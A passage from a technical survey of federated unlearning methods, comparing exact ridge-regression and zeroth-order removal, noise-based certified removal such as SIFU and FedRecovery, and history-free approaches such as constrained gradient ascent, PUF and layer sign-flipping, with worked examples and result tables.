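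The first term is the squared prediction error. The second keeps the entries of $W$ small, and the operator sets its strength $\gamma > 0$. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so $F^\top(FW - Y) + \gamma W = 0$, which gives

$$W = (S + \gamma I)^{-1} G, \qquad S = F^\top F, \quad G = F^\top Y .$$

$S$ multiplies features with features and $G$ multiplies features with labels. Every record adds its own products to both, so $S$ and $G$ are the sums of the clients' matrices $S_k$ and $G_k$. When client $c$ leaves, the server computes

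$$W' = (S - S_c + \gamma I)^{-1}(G - G_c),$$

which is the formula for training on the other clients' records alone. Training involves no randomness, so the removal is exact. The saved sums also match those of a federation that client $c$ never joined, so the stronger guarantee holds too.

In a small example, each record has one ordinary feature and a second feature that always equals 1. Client A has the records (1, 1) with label 6 and (−1, 1) with label 2. Client B has (2, 1) with label 13, and $\gamma = 2$. Then

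$$S_A = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\; G_A = \begin{pmatrix}4\\8\end{pmatrix},\; S_B = \begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix},\; G_B = \begin{pmatrix}26\\13\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrices from A and B together give $W = (3, 3)$. After the server subtracts B's matrices, it solves for $W$ again and gets $(1, 2)$, exactly what A's records alone give.

A's matrices are the same whether or not B takes part, so forward coupling cannot arise. *One-Shot Federated Ridge Regression* (Alsulaimawi, 2026) contrasts these matrices with gradients, which depend on the current model. If some clients drop out before sending anything, the server still gets the exact solution for those that remain, and a removal works like a late dropout. Corrected replay also recovered the exact answer when A's updates were linear, but it needed the saved sequence of models.

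Summing clients' matrices to train a head predates its use for unlearning. *Accelerating Heterogeneous Federated Learning with Closed-form Classifiers* (2024) and *AFL* (2024) both did so on frozen features, and Quan and colleagues kept the sums as running totals that they updated for additions and deletions.

### Who keeps the matrices

With 768 features, $S$ has 589,824 entries and takes about 2.4 MB at four bytes each. For ten classes, $G$ adds 31 kB. Neither grows with the number of rounds, clients or records. Replaying the training of a ten-class head by 20 clients in each of 120 rounds would need 74 MB of saved updates. $S$ grows with the square of the number of features, so 4,096 features would take 67 MB. Quan and colleagues prove that a sum of the feature vectors could not replace $S$. The records (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same sum as (1, 1) and (0, 0), but the two pairs lead to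 different heads.

The server keeps only the totals. A departing client recomputes its own matrices and sends them to the server to be subtracted, so nobody has to store matrices for each client. This works only if the client still has its records or their saved features, and if the frozen network gives the same features as before.

The server could guard against this by storing every client's matrices, which would take 240 MB for 100 clients and 2.4 TB for a million. Otherwise it must request all the remaining clients' matrices again, which amounts to retraining in a single round.

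If the server keeps only totals, it must also trust the departing client to subtract the records it contributed, as the proofs assume. A malicious client could subtract something else and damage the model, and the server would have no copy of the client's contribution to check against.

### Rounding errors

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so subtracting a matrix does not quite undo adding it. With four significant digits, 1,000 + 0.3 is stored as 1,000, and subtracting 1,000 leaves 0 instead of 0.3.

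Quan and colleagues measured the relative difference between their head and one trained on the pooled data. It was about 0.5% with 32-bit sums and about 1.4 parts in a billion with 64-bit sums, which take twice the storage. Rounding in each further addition or subtraction changes an entry by about one part in $10^{16}$ of the total, so even a million requests should add at most about one part in ten billion to the error in the sums.

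A second version updates the inverse matrix directly instead of solving again, which is faster when few records change. Errors can build up because each update starts from the previous result. The paper recommends returning to the full solution when the calculation becomes unstable. The server needs an up-to-date $S$ to do this, but the printed algorithm for this version updates only the inverse and $G$.

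An operator could ensure that no rounding error is left after removal by converting every product to a whole number of small units before adding. Whole-number sums are exact, and secure aggregation already relies on them.

### What the matrices reveal

Each column of a client's $G_k$ is the sum of its feature vectors for one class. If a client has only one record in a class, it sends that record's feature vector itself. *Parametric Feature Transfer* (2024) found that an attacker with similar data can turn raw features into close copies of the private training images. A request to delete one record also exposes its features, because the matrices to subtract contain only that record.

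$S_k$ can also reveal individual records. *Differentially Private One-Shot Federated Inference for Linear Mixed Models* (Hanada, Shimokawa and Maruo, 2026) gives the example of a clinic that records whether each of its three patients tested positive for Covid-19, is male, and used drive-through testing. The clinic's matrix has a 1 in the first two diagonal places and 0 everywhere else. This means that one patient tested positive, a different patient was male, and nobody used the drive-through, which determines all three records except for their order.

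Secure aggregation can hide each client's matrices during training because the server needs only their sums. But if only one client leaves in a round, the sum to subtract is that client's own matrices, so the operator would have to combine several departures in one round to keep them hidden. Secure aggregation does not fit the faster version, which stacks the clients' messages instead of adding them.

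Adding noise is another remedy, and both Alsulaimawi and Hanada and colleagues have each client add it to its matrices once, before sending them. Client-level removal stays exact if the server subtracts the same noisy matrices, so the client must keep them or be able to regenerate the noise. Subtracting freshly computed clean matrices would leave the old noise in the totals. Strong noise makes the solution unstable, and Alsulaimawi advises against adding noise to each client's matrices for privacy budgets below $\epsilon = 0.5$.

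Even if the matrices stay secret, the two published heads may expose a deleted record. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, showed this for models trained in one place. For ridge regression,

$$(S + \gamma I)(W - W') = F_c^\top (Y_c - F_c W').$$

In the example, the left side is (18, 9). The second feature is always 1, so dividing by 9 gives B's record, (2, 1). The new head predicts 4 for this record, so B's label is 4 + 9 = 13. Any client that receives both heads could try this calculation.

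A real attacker would not know $S$, but Bertran and colleagues estimated it from public data of the same kind and reconstructed deleted census records almost perfectly. They also recovered images from heads trained on fixed features. They fully retrained the models after deletion, so better unlearning would not have prevented the attack. A client that leaves with many records exposes only a weighted sum of the records' features, which makes individual records harder to recover.

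### Accuracy, time and traffic of the ridge head

Quan and colleagues used 100 clients and two frozen networks with 768 features, DINOv2 for images and a version of RoBERTa for text. They compared their system with federated averaging, FATS and Exact-Fun, each of which trained a linear head on the same features.

| Dataset | Ridge head | Federated averaging | FATS | Exact-Fun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
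| CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 97.4% | 96.3% | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.4% | 85.7% | 86.2% | 84.7% |
| FEMNIST characters | 80.8% | 76.2% | 72.2% | 75.6% |
| Sentiment140 tweets | 82.9% | 82.6% | 82.6% | 81.9% |

The ridge head scored within 0.04 points of one trained on the pooled data. The other methods minimise a different loss, so their lower scores are not caused by their removal guarantees.

Removing a random 20% of CIFAR-10 records took about 45 seconds. The clients' calculations took six of those, and coordinating the clients took most of the rest. FATS and Exact-Fun had to retrain almost from the start. In a stream of 200 single-record requests, those two often required no work, but occasional retraining made them orders of magnitude slower overall. All the methods reused saved features, so these times exclude running the frozen network.

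Comparing removal with retraining by federated averaging overstates the speedup, because a ridge head can be retrained in one round, with the remaining clients sending their matrices again. If a random 20% of records are deleted, nearly every client has to send a subtraction, so removal takes about as many messages as retraining. Removal saves the most messages when only one of 100 clients leaves, because it takes one message and retraining takes 99.

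The system reduces the number of rounds more reliably than it reduces traffic. With ridge regression, a CIFAR-10 client uploads about 2.4 MB once. Under federated averaging, it would take part in 24 of the 120 rounds on average and upload 0.7 MB in total, because a ten-class head is small. For 100 classes, a client uploads 2.7 MB with ridge regression and 7.4 MB with federated averaging. Sending only half of $S$, which is symmetric, would nearly halve the ridge uploads.

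### What the frozen network has to provide

A ridge head's accuracy depends heavily on the pretrained network. Bertran and colleagues' ridge head for CIFAR-10 reached 48.7% on 4,096 random features, compared with 98% on DINOv2 features.

Subtraction also removes nothing from the frozen network. If a hospital's scans helped to train or fine-tune it, they still influence every prediction after the hospital's matrices are gone. This could happen in a setup like Quan and colleagues' text experiment, where the RoBERTa model was pretrained on tweets and the clients' records are also tweets. An operator would have to know what the pretraining data contained before promising complete removal.

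The operator must also choose $\gamma$ without using the clients' data, or treat it as given, because retraining without a client might lead to a different $\gamma$. Replacing the frozen network makes the saved matrices useless, so every client has to send new ones.

The sums work as described only when each client holds complete records. *VAFL* (2026) covers clients that hold different features of the same records, where some of the calculations require collaboration. Linearised networks can use similar algebra, but they only approximate full networks, and certified methods add noise to mask the error.

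### Training from changes in the loss

The exact method by Yin and colleagues can train a whole network and still save little. Its clients never compute a gradient. Instead, a client picks a random direction $z$ as long as the model, moves the parameters slightly forwards and backwards along it, and measures the loss $\ell$ at both points:

$$g = \frac{\ell(w + \mu z) - \ell(w - \mu z)}{2\mu} .$$

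It then changes the model by $-\eta g z$. This method is called zeroth-order optimisation. Suppose the loss is $(w_1-2)^2 + (w_2-1)^2$, the model is at (0, 0), the direction is (1, −1) and $\mu = 0.1$. The losses at (0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1) are 4.82 and 5.22, so $g = -2$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the model moves to (0.2, −0.2) and the loss falls from 5 to 4.68.

The server draws a pool of 4,096 random seeds before training, and any device can regenerate the same direction from the same seed. A client therefore reports only how far it moved along each direction. The model after round $r$ is

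$$w^r = w^0 - \eta \sum_{k=1}^{4096} a_k^r z_k ,$$

where $a_k^r$ is the running total for direction $k$. At four bytes per number, the totals take 16 kB, whether the network has 11 million parameters or 3 billion.

### Saved state and removal

The server saves the totals and the list of sampled clients from every round. A client saves, for each local step, its totals so far, the records in the batch and the seeds it used. Unlike the ridge matrices, this saved state grows with the length of training. In the 300-round CIFAR-10 experiment, with ten local steps per round, the totals take about 4.9 MB on the server and about the same on an average client. FATS saves whole models, which for the same network would take about 13 GB on the server and about the same on an average client.

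To remove a record, the system restarts from the first local step that used it, as FATS does.

Forward coupling exists here because every reported number depends on the model at that moment. It does no harm because the system never reuses an old number with a different model. The record doesn't affect anything before its first use, and the system recomputes everything after that. Yin and colleagues prove that the removal is exact for both the model and the saved state.

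With these settings, recomputation is almost certain. If each client holds 500 images and uses 32 per step, a given image has a 4.8% chance of being used in any round. On average, it is first used after about 21 rounds, so removing one image after training means repeating about 280 of the 300 rounds.

The noisy version of the method can sometimes keep a step that used the removed record. Suppose the record gave a true value of 2, its substitute gives 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

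- If the saved noisy value is 1.2, it was at least as likely to come from the substitute, and the system keeps it.
- If the saved value is 2.5, it was only 37% as likely to come from the substitute, and the system keeps it with that probability. Otherwise it reflects the value about the midpoint of 1.5, giving 0.5, and retrains from the next step.

Together these rules give the new value exactly the distribution it would have had without the record. In this example the system rejects 38% of saved values, and five times as much noise would cut that to 8%. Keeping a value leaves the model unchanged, so all later measurements remain valid. Checking a step takes at most four loss calculations, whereas repeating it on all ten clients takes 640.

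### Results and limits of zeroth-order training

After 15 removal requests on CIFAR-10, the noisy version had sent 389 MB, 99.5% less than FATS but only 5.7% less than retraining with the same zeroth-order method, so most of the saving comes from zeroth-order training. For the 3-billion-parameter language model, five requests took 1.9 MB with noise and 12.4 MB without, while Oblivionis, a method that exchanges small adapters, needed 27 GB. The zeroth-order method also used less GPU memory, 6.6 GB compared with 11.2 GB, because it does not store the intermediate results needed to compute gradients.

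Accuracy is the main weakness. The table shows results before any removal, with moderately non-IID clients.

| Dataset | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 83.8% | 82.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 63.9% | 66.9% |
| SVHN | 19.59% | 19.56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 21.1% | 21.1% |

In the FedCARE tests described earlier, retraining a network of the same type with ordinary gradients reached 80.4% on CIFAR-10. The SVHN score is especially weak. The digit 1 makes up 19.59% of that test set, and two rival zeroth-order methods got exactly the same score, so these models probably predicted "1" for every image. After the removals, accuracy was within 2.8 points of retraining on all four datasets, but a small gap is easier to achieve when both models have learned little.

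The fixed pool of directions is one reason to expect low accuracy. In the two-parameter example, if (1, −1) were the only direction, the lowest loss the model could reach would be 4.5, at (0.5, −0.5). Training would stop there because the measured slope is zero, even though the loss is zero at (2, 1). The pool has only 4,096 directions for a model with 11 million parameters. Yin and colleagues prove convergence only along the directions in the pool and need an extra assumption to extend the result to the full model. A larger pool did not reliably help. On Fashion-MNIST, without noise and with three directions per record, accuracy fell from 68.1% to 64.3% as the pool grew from 1,024 to 8,192 directions.

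The proofs also cover only the removal of records. Every client must keep at least one full batch (32 records in these experiments), so a client cannot use the procedure to leave entirely. The argument behind FATS should extend to a client leaving, because it depends only on which clients the server sampled, but Yin and colleagues do not prove this.

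## Removal with added noise and a proven bound

The exact methods above limit what a federation can train or how it can train. Certified methods stay closer to ordinary federated averaging. They bring the model near the one that retraining would give, then add enough random noise to hide the remaining difference.

### How noise hides a difference

In the two-client example, FedEraser ended at 2.75 and retraining at 1.75, so anyone who sees 2.75 knows that retraining did not produce it. The server can hide this difference by adding a random amount before publishing. If that amount is drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3, a published value of 4.1 is only about 1.2 times as likely to come from 2.75 as from 1.75, which is little evidence of which value the server started from.

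The $(\epsilon, \delta)$ certificate defined earlier limits that evidence by requiring that the probability of any set of results after removal be at most $e^{\epsilon}$ times its probability after retraining, plus $\delta$, and vice versa. Here the retrained model also receives noise, so the certificate compares removal with a noisy version of retraining.

If the two models are at most a distance $\Delta$ apart before noise is added, the standard rule, which FedADP also uses, sets the noise's standard deviation to $\sigma = \Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}/\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, $\sigma$ is about $3.1\Delta$. The table applies the rule to the two-client example.

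| Model after removal | Distance from 1.75 | Noise for $\epsilon = 1$ | Noise for $\epsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedEraser, 2.75 | 1 | 3.1 | 31 |
| Naive replay, −0.75 | 2.5 | 7.8 | 78 |
| Joint model left unchanged, 5.25 | 3.5 | 10.9 | 109 |

All of these would ruin a model whose right answer is about 2, so a method has to make the distance small before adding noise. It also needs an upper limit on the distance without retraining.

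As with FedADP, the noise does more harm in larger models because every parameter receives it. For the network with 1.66 million parameters, the noise vector at $\epsilon = 1$ would be about 4,000 times as long as the difference it hides.

### SIFU: roll back, add noise and resume

Fraboni, Van Waerebeke and colleagues (2022), in *SIFU*, have the server track each client's influence during training.

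1. In every round, the server measures how far the combined update of all the clients lies from the combined update without client $c$. Call this distance $\Delta_c$.
2. It updates a running limit on the client's total influence, $\Psi_{new} = B^K\,\Psi_{old} + \Delta_c$, where $K$ is the number of local steps per round and $B$ depends on the shape of the loss.
3. It chooses $\sigma$ in advance and uses the noise rule to find the largest influence that this much noise can hide. For each client, it keeps the last global model at which $\Psi$ was within that limit.
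4. When client $c$ leaves, the server takes that client's saved model, adds the noise and resumes training with the remaining clients.

Further training cannot weaken the certificate, because the remaining clients' data would affect a noisy retrained model in the same way.

The factor $B$ accounts for forward coupling. For step size $\eta$ and maximum curvature $\beta$, it is 1 for a convex loss and $1 + \eta\beta$ for a smooth non-convex loss. It is below 1 for a strongly convex loss, so the influence of earlier rounds fades. In the two-client example, $\Delta_c$ for client B is 2 in every round, because including client B always makes the average update 2 higher than client A's own.

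| After round | True gap | Strongly convex limit | Convex limit | General smooth limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 6 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 7.5 | 20 | 227 |

All three limits are correct, but the last one, the general limit that applies to neural networks, soon becomes too large to be useful. Fraboni and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with a step size of 0.01 and five local steps. With these settings, if the largest curvature were 10, the general limit would multiply the first round's influence by more than $10^{20}$ over 100 rounds.

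They therefore set $B = 1$ for every model, although their theorem allows this only for convex losses and only their MNIST model, a logistic regression, is convex. To support this choice, they measured the true gap in many training runs on all five of their datasets, and it never exceeded the limit. This makes the limit plausible for similar networks, but the certificate for non-convex models is based on observation instead of proof. The proof also assumes that every client trains on all its data in every round, while the experiments sampled 5 to 20 of the 100 clients. It does not assume bounded gradients, because the server measures each client's influence directly.

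SIFU stores one global model per client and a few numbers. For the 20 organisations with a 7-billion-parameter model, that is at most 280 GB, a hundredth of the 28 TB needed to store all client updates. Clients that reach the limit in the same round can share a saved model. SIFU can also run with secure aggregation, since a client can compute its $\Delta_c$ from the new global model and its local one. The server has to trust that number, and a client that understates it would leave more of its influence behind.

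In the experiments, each client held 100 records, and ten clients left in each of three successive requests. After each request, training continued until the model reached a set accuracy on the remaining clients' data, such as 90% on CIFAR-10. Fraboni and colleagues report that SIFU was on average 52% faster than retraining, counted in rounds, while FedEraser needed 12% more rounds than retraining. Adding noise to the final model without rolling back never produced the required accuracy. SIFU's models were slightly more accurate than retrained ones on the removed clients' data, which suggests that a little of those clients' influence remained, as the certificate permits.

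How far the server rolls back depends on which client leaves. Ng and colleagues note that removing a client with rare data can affect the shared model disproportionately. Such a client would reach its limit early, so rolling back to remove it would save little work.

### What a certificate with ε = 10 allows

These results used $\epsilon = 10$ and $\delta = 0.01$. Since $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, the bound allows a result that retraining would produce once in 22,000 runs to occur after every removal. The noise is 0.31 times the distance it hides. An observer who knew both possible models could identify which one produced a noisy result about 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At $\epsilon = 1$, the same rule would reduce this to 56%.

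The noise rule itself fails at this setting. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, point out that the rule's proof covers only $\epsilon$ below 1, and they derive the exact condition:

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma} - \frac{\epsilon\sigma}{\Delta}\right) - e^{\epsilon}\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma} - \frac{\epsilon\sigma}{\Delta}\right) \le \delta ,$$

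where $\Phi(t)$ is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below $t$. At SIFU's noise level and $\epsilon = 10$, the left side is about 0.04, so the certificate holds with $\delta = 0.04$ and not the stated 0.01. About 13% more noise would restore it. At $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$ the old rule has the opposite fault, because 1.9 times the distance is enough and the rule asks for 3.1. The mistake is common. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, list a dozen papers that applied such rules where they do not hold.

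A larger problem is that much of SIFU's speed comes from its weak certificate. On CIFAR-10, with $\sigma = 0.05$, the server could keep a model that a client had influenced by up to 0.16. Under the paper's rule, $\epsilon = 1$ would lower that limit to 0.016. The server would then have to roll back much further, or add ten times as much noise and repair the extra damage it causes.

### Groups and repeated removals

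After a removal, SIFU's training history consists of the old rounds up to the rollback point, followed by the new ones. The server uses this history to compute the influence of the next client to be removed. If that removal goes back past an earlier rollback point, the server adds fresh noise at the new one. The previously removed client had less influence there than at its own rollback point, so the new noise hides its influence too. Fraboni and colleagues use this argument to prove that the $(\epsilon, \delta)$ guarantee still holds for every removed client.

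The guarantee covers each client separately. When several leave together, the server rolls back far enough for the most influential one, but their joint influence can be much larger. Suppose 100 clients start from $w = 0$, ten of them send an update of 10 and the rest send 0. The average is 1. Without one of the ten it is 0.91, and without all ten it is 0, so the group's influence is 11 times that of any one member. The same problem affects SIFU's MNIST test, where the ten clients that left together held all the images of one digit. For each of them, the guarantee is relative to a model trained without that client, which still learned the digit from the other nine.

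*Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026) studies federations without a central server. For strongly convex losses, it proves that noise with variance proportional to $m^2/n^2$ is enough to remove $m$ of $n$ items, so the standard deviation grows in proportion to the number of removals.

Publishing a new model after each removal weakens the guarantee in another way, since each noisy model that contains some of a client's influence gives an observer more information about that influence. Zhao and colleagues prove that $m$ such models with equal influence and noise reveal as much as one model with the noise divided by $\sqrt{m}$, so four models reveal as much as one with half the noise. This happens in SIFU when a later rollback passes an earlier one, because the server then adds noise to a second model that the earlier client influenced. An operator can plan for a fixed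 number of releases and add more noise from the start, but that makes every model less accurate. *Fully Decentralized Certified Unlearning* (2025) expresses this limit as a deletion capacity, the largest number of removals for which a method can keep its $(\epsilon, \delta)$ guarantee while its error stays within a set tolerance.

### FedRecovery: subtract the residuals

*FedRecovery* (2023) starts from the finished model and needs no further training. The server subtracts a weighted sum of gradient residuals and adds Gaussian noise. A residual is how much the departing client changed the combined gradient in one round. In the two-client example, B's residual is 2 in every round.

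The result depends heavily on the weights. If every residual counts fully, the server subtracts 6 from 5.25 and gets −0.75, the same as naive replay. Full weighting matches naive replay for any model, because removing the client's direct effect from each round leaves only the other clients' saved updates. The right weights in this example are ¼, ½ and 1, because A's training halves the effect of an earlier shift in every round. With these weights, the server subtracts 3.5 and gets exactly 1.75. For a neural network, the right weights depend on curvature that the server does not know, so the noise has to mask the resulting error.

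The server needs the gradient history because any client might leave. If it could fix the weights in advance, it could instead keep one running sum per client, which would take 280 GB in total for the 20 organisations. In *Differentially private federated unlearning mechanism based on update residuals*, Wang, Zhai and colleagues propose a related method that aims to reduce the storage needed for old gradients.

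*FedRecovery* does not assume convexity and reports models that perform similarly to retrained ones. But a proof for general networks still needs a limit on how quickly two training runs can drift apart, and SIFU's table shows how fast such a limit can grow when it is based on smoothness alone. An operator would have to know the limit for its own network before trusting a particular amount of noise.

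In a later test, *Federated Unlearning with Gradient Descent and Conflict Mitigation* (2024) continued training after the removal and found that FedRecovery's model moved back towards its state before the removal, and that the success rate of the removed client's backdoor rose again.

This result is hard to reconcile with a strong certificate. If the unlearned model were nearly indistinguishable from a retrained one, the same further training would revive the backdoor about equally often in both. Either the noise in that test was too small to give a useful $\epsilon$, or the test did not meet the proof's assumptions.

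### Forgettable Federated Linear Learning

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Forgettable Federated Linear Learning with Certified Data Unlearning*, change the model so that convexity holds by construction. They start from a pretrained network with parameters $w_p$ and train only its linear approximation,

$$\tilde f(x; w) = f(x; w_p) + \nabla f(x; w_p)\cdot(w - w_p) .$$

With a squared-error loss and a penalty on large parameters, training the linearized network is ridge regression with the network's gradients as features. Clients still train by federated averaging. The saved matrix that makes removal exact for a ridge head has one entry for each pair of parameters. Here it would have trillions of entries, so the server estimates the curvature from its own dataset instead.

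After the last round, every client sends its gradient at the final model. To remove a client, the server averages the other clients' gradients to get $g$ and takes one Newton step, $w' = w - H^{-1}g$, where $H$ is the estimated curvature. The server finds this step by ordinary gradient descent on its own data, without writing out $H$.

In the two-client example, A's gradient at 5.25 is 3.25 and the curvature is 1, so the step ends at 2, A's ideal value. Retraining would also reach 2 if it ran longer than three rounds. If the server estimated a curvature of 0.8 from its data, the step would be 4.06 and the result 1.19. The error grows with the length of the step, so it is largest when the departing client had moved the model far from the remaining clients' ideal values.

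The server keeps no past models, and neither the departing nor the remaining clients do any work during the removal. But the server must store a final gradient for each client, and each gradient takes as much space as a model. For 100 clients and the 1.66-million-parameter network, the gradients take up 670 MB. They were also computed at the original final model. If a second client leaves, the server can go back to that model and remove both clients in one step, but this requires keeping a model that the first client influenced.

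Jin and colleagues use "certified" in a weaker sense, since they add no noise and give no $\epsilon$ or $\delta$. They prove a bound on the expected squared distance from the retrained model, with one term for training that stops short of the optimum, one for the server's solver, and one for the mismatch between the server's data and the remaining clients' data. The first term does not shrink with more rounds when clients disagree. For A and B, that term alone allows a distance of about 11, while the actual distance is 0.25, so noise scaled to the bound would destroy the model.

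The proof needs strong convexity, which holds for the trained models. The last term is small under the assumption that all clients' data come from one distribution, but this assumption fails in most federations. The table shows results with IID clients, one of whom had planted a backdoor. For the last three datasets, only a linear head was trained on top of a frozen pretrained model.

| Dataset | Test accuracy: removal / retrained | Backdoor success: removal / retrained |
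|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.1% / 96.3% | 7.2% / 3.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.4% / 86.6% | 7.3% / 4.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 65.2% / 65.1% | 17.8% / 12.3% |
| DomainNet | 89.7% / 89.7% | 7.6% / 8.9% |
| ImageNet, 20 classes | 93.1% / 93.1% | 6.1% / 5.5% |
| Flowers | 95.3% / 97.1% | 6.0% / 12.5% |

The method does best when only a head is trained, but in that case an exact ridge head is also available. It lost six points on MNIST, and four to nine points with non-IID clients. Linearising the network lost at most 1.8 points on these datasets compared with ordinary training, but the networks were small and pretrained. The penalty also needs tuning. On MNIST the backdoor returned when the penalty was too strong, and on CIFAR-10 removal worked less well when the penalty was too weak.

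Jin and colleagues report how much computation their method uses but not how long removal takes. One pass of the server's solver took 4.2 billion operations on MNIST, about a seventh of what a pass would take with all the training data.

### Certifying a model by its gradient

A strongly convex loss allows a tighter certificate that needs no training history. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) adapts the approach of Neel and colleagues for models trained in one place. If the loss curves upwards by at least $\lambda$ in every direction, a model whose gradient on the remaining data has length $g$ lies within $g/\lambda$ of the optimum, however it was trained. Two models with gradients of at most this length are therefore at most $2g/\lambda$ apart, and the server scales its noise to that distance. An outsider can check the removal with one pass over the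 remaining data, by confirming that the gradient is small and that the operator added the noise.

This could turn the linear method into a certified one if the remaining clients used one round to compute their gradients at the altered model. The noise would depend heavily on how well the server had solved the problem. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the penalty that worked best on MNIST, a gradient of length 0.001 permits a distance of 0.2, which at $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$ requires noise of about 0.6 per parameter by the standard rule. Cutting the gradient to 0.00001 reduces the noise to 0.006, but the remaining clients would probably have to train for more rounds to get the gradient that small.

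## Removal without any stored history

The gradient certificate above needs no training history, but it holds only for strongly convex losses. Several methods for ordinary neural networks also keep no history, but none has a proof that the removal worked. They start from the finished model, undo some of what it learned from the departing client, and have the remaining clients train for a few more rounds to restore the model's performance.

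### Raising the loss within a limit

Training lowers the loss on a client's data, so the obvious way to forget that data is to raise the loss with gradient steps in the opposite direction. However, the usual loss has no upper limit. In the two-client example, suppose B starts from the joint model, 5.25, and each step moves the model away from B's target of 10 by half the current distance. The model goes to 2.88, then −0.69, then −6.03, and keeps moving away.

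Halimi, Kadhe and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Unlearning*, therefore confine the model to a ball around a reference model. If $F_i(w)$ is the loss on the data of departing client $i$, that client solves

$$\max_w F_i(w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|w - w_{ref}\| \le \delta .$$

The reference $w_{ref}$ is the average of the other clients' last local models. The departing client can compute it without seeing those models, because it knows the final global model $w^T$ and its own last local model $w_i$:

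$$w_{ref} = \frac{N w^T - w_i}{N-1},$$

where $N$ is the number of clients.

1. The client starts from $w_{ref}$ and makes five passes over its data. For each batch $b$ it takes a step that raises the loss, $w' = w + \eta \nabla F_i(w; b)$.
2. If $w'$ lies outside the ball, the client projects it back to the nearest point on the surface, $w_{ref} + \delta\,(w' - w_{ref})/\|w' - w_{ref}\|$.
3. It sends the result to the server as the new global model, and the remaining clients continue ordinary federated averaging from there.

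In the example, $w_{ref}$ is 2 × 5.25 − 7.25 = 3.25, which is A's local model from round 3. Halimi and colleagues set $\delta$ to a third of the distance from $w_{ref}$ to a random model. If we use the untrained model, 0, as the random model, $\delta$ is 1.08 and the ascent ends at the edge of the ball, 2.17. That is close to A's target of 2, but partly by luck. $w_{ref}$ carries B's influence through forward coupling, since A computed it from a shared model that B had pulled up to 4.5.

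The server stores only the current model, but the departing client must have kept its last local model. The client stops its gradient ascent early if the model being updated comes within a set distance of that local model. As printed, this rule makes little sense, because the ascent moves away from the local model. Halimi and colleagues probably meant the client to stop once the distance became too large.

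The paper reports that its method needs 5 to 24 times less communication than retraining. The tests used five or ten clients, one of which had planted a backdoor or flipped many of its images. The savings were smaller on MNIST. To reach 98.13% accuracy after a backdoor, the method needed 167 MB of uploads and retraining needed 453 MB, or 2.7 times as much. With four remaining clients and a 6.7 MB network, that is about six recovery rounds and 17 retraining rounds. In the flipped-image test, the uploads correspond to 21 recovery rounds and 39 retraining rounds, a factor of 1.8. One recovery round brought accuracy to 95.3% and the backdoor's success rate down to 11.4%.

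### Reversing a fresh update

Mora, Mazzocca and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Unlearning Made Practical*, object that Halimi's method needs every client to take part in the last round, needs the departing client to keep its last model, and has several thresholds to tune. In their own method, PUF, the departing client trains normally for one more round and the server applies its update backwards:

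$$w' = w + \Delta^{+} - \eta_u \Delta^{-} .$$

Here $\Delta^{+}$ and $\Delta^{-}$ are the weighted sums of the updates from the remaining and the departing clients. The server can do this in an ordinary round, or hold a special round with only the departing clients, in which case $\Delta^{+}$ drops out. Mora and colleagues use $\eta_u = 20$ in the first case and 2 in the second. With ten equal clients, one of them departing, the server subtracts twice the departing client's update in both cases, because that update has a weight of a tenth in an ordinary round and 1 in a special round.

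If the model starts at 5.25, B's fresh update is 2.375, so a special round gives 5.25 − 2 × 2.375 = 0.5. The update cannot grow without limit, as it can in gradient ascent, because ordinary training slows down near a minimum. PUF may therefore do little if the model already fits the client's records almost perfectly, since the fresh update is then close to zero.

### Flipping the sign of one layer

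*NoT* (Khalil, Brunswic and colleagues, 2025) requires only a request from the departing client. The server multiplies the weights of the first layer by −1, and the remaining clients then train the model again. Suppose a hidden unit computes max(0, 2x) and the next layer multiplies the result by 3, so an input of 1 gives 6. After the flip, the unit computes max(0, −2x), and the same input gives 0. The later layers no longer fit the first one and have to change a great deal. The first layer still responds to the same patterns with the opposite sign, so Khalil and colleagues expect recovery to be faster than training from a random start. Flipping two consecutive layers can have no effect, because the two changes cancel.

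Their theory supports part of this. They prove a minimum length of later training needed to change the difference between the losses on removed and retained data. This minimum is high when training starts from an undisturbed model, so fast forgetting requires a strong disturbance, but they do not prove that a strong disturbance leads to forgetting. A second theorem, on why recovery is fast, does not cover the common ReLU units.

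### What the first step contributes

In the two-client example, A's training would bring any starting model to 2, including the unaltered joint model.

| First step | Model after it | After 1 recovery round | After 3 recovery rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.25 | 3.63 | 2.41 |
| Ascent within a ball | 2.17 | 2.08 | 2.02 |
| PUF | 0.50 | 1.25 | 1.81 |
| Sign flip | −5.25 | −1.63 | 1.09 |

When the loss has a single lowest point, the first step affects only how quickly training reaches it. Neural networks, however, have many sets of parameters that fit the remaining data, and some of these also fit the removed data, so further training can stop at a model that has forgotten very little. Khalil and colleagues show this in experiments with ten clients that hold similar data. The first dataset is Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 categories.

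| Dataset and network | Method | Accuracy on retained data | Accuracy on removed data | Traffic compared with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101, vision transformer | Retraining | 99.7% | 48.3% | 100% |
| | Further training only | 100.0% | 94.2% | 93% |
| | Ascent within a ball | 73.3% | 61.4% | 3% |
| | NoT | 99.7% | 50.8% | 46% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Retraining | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100% |
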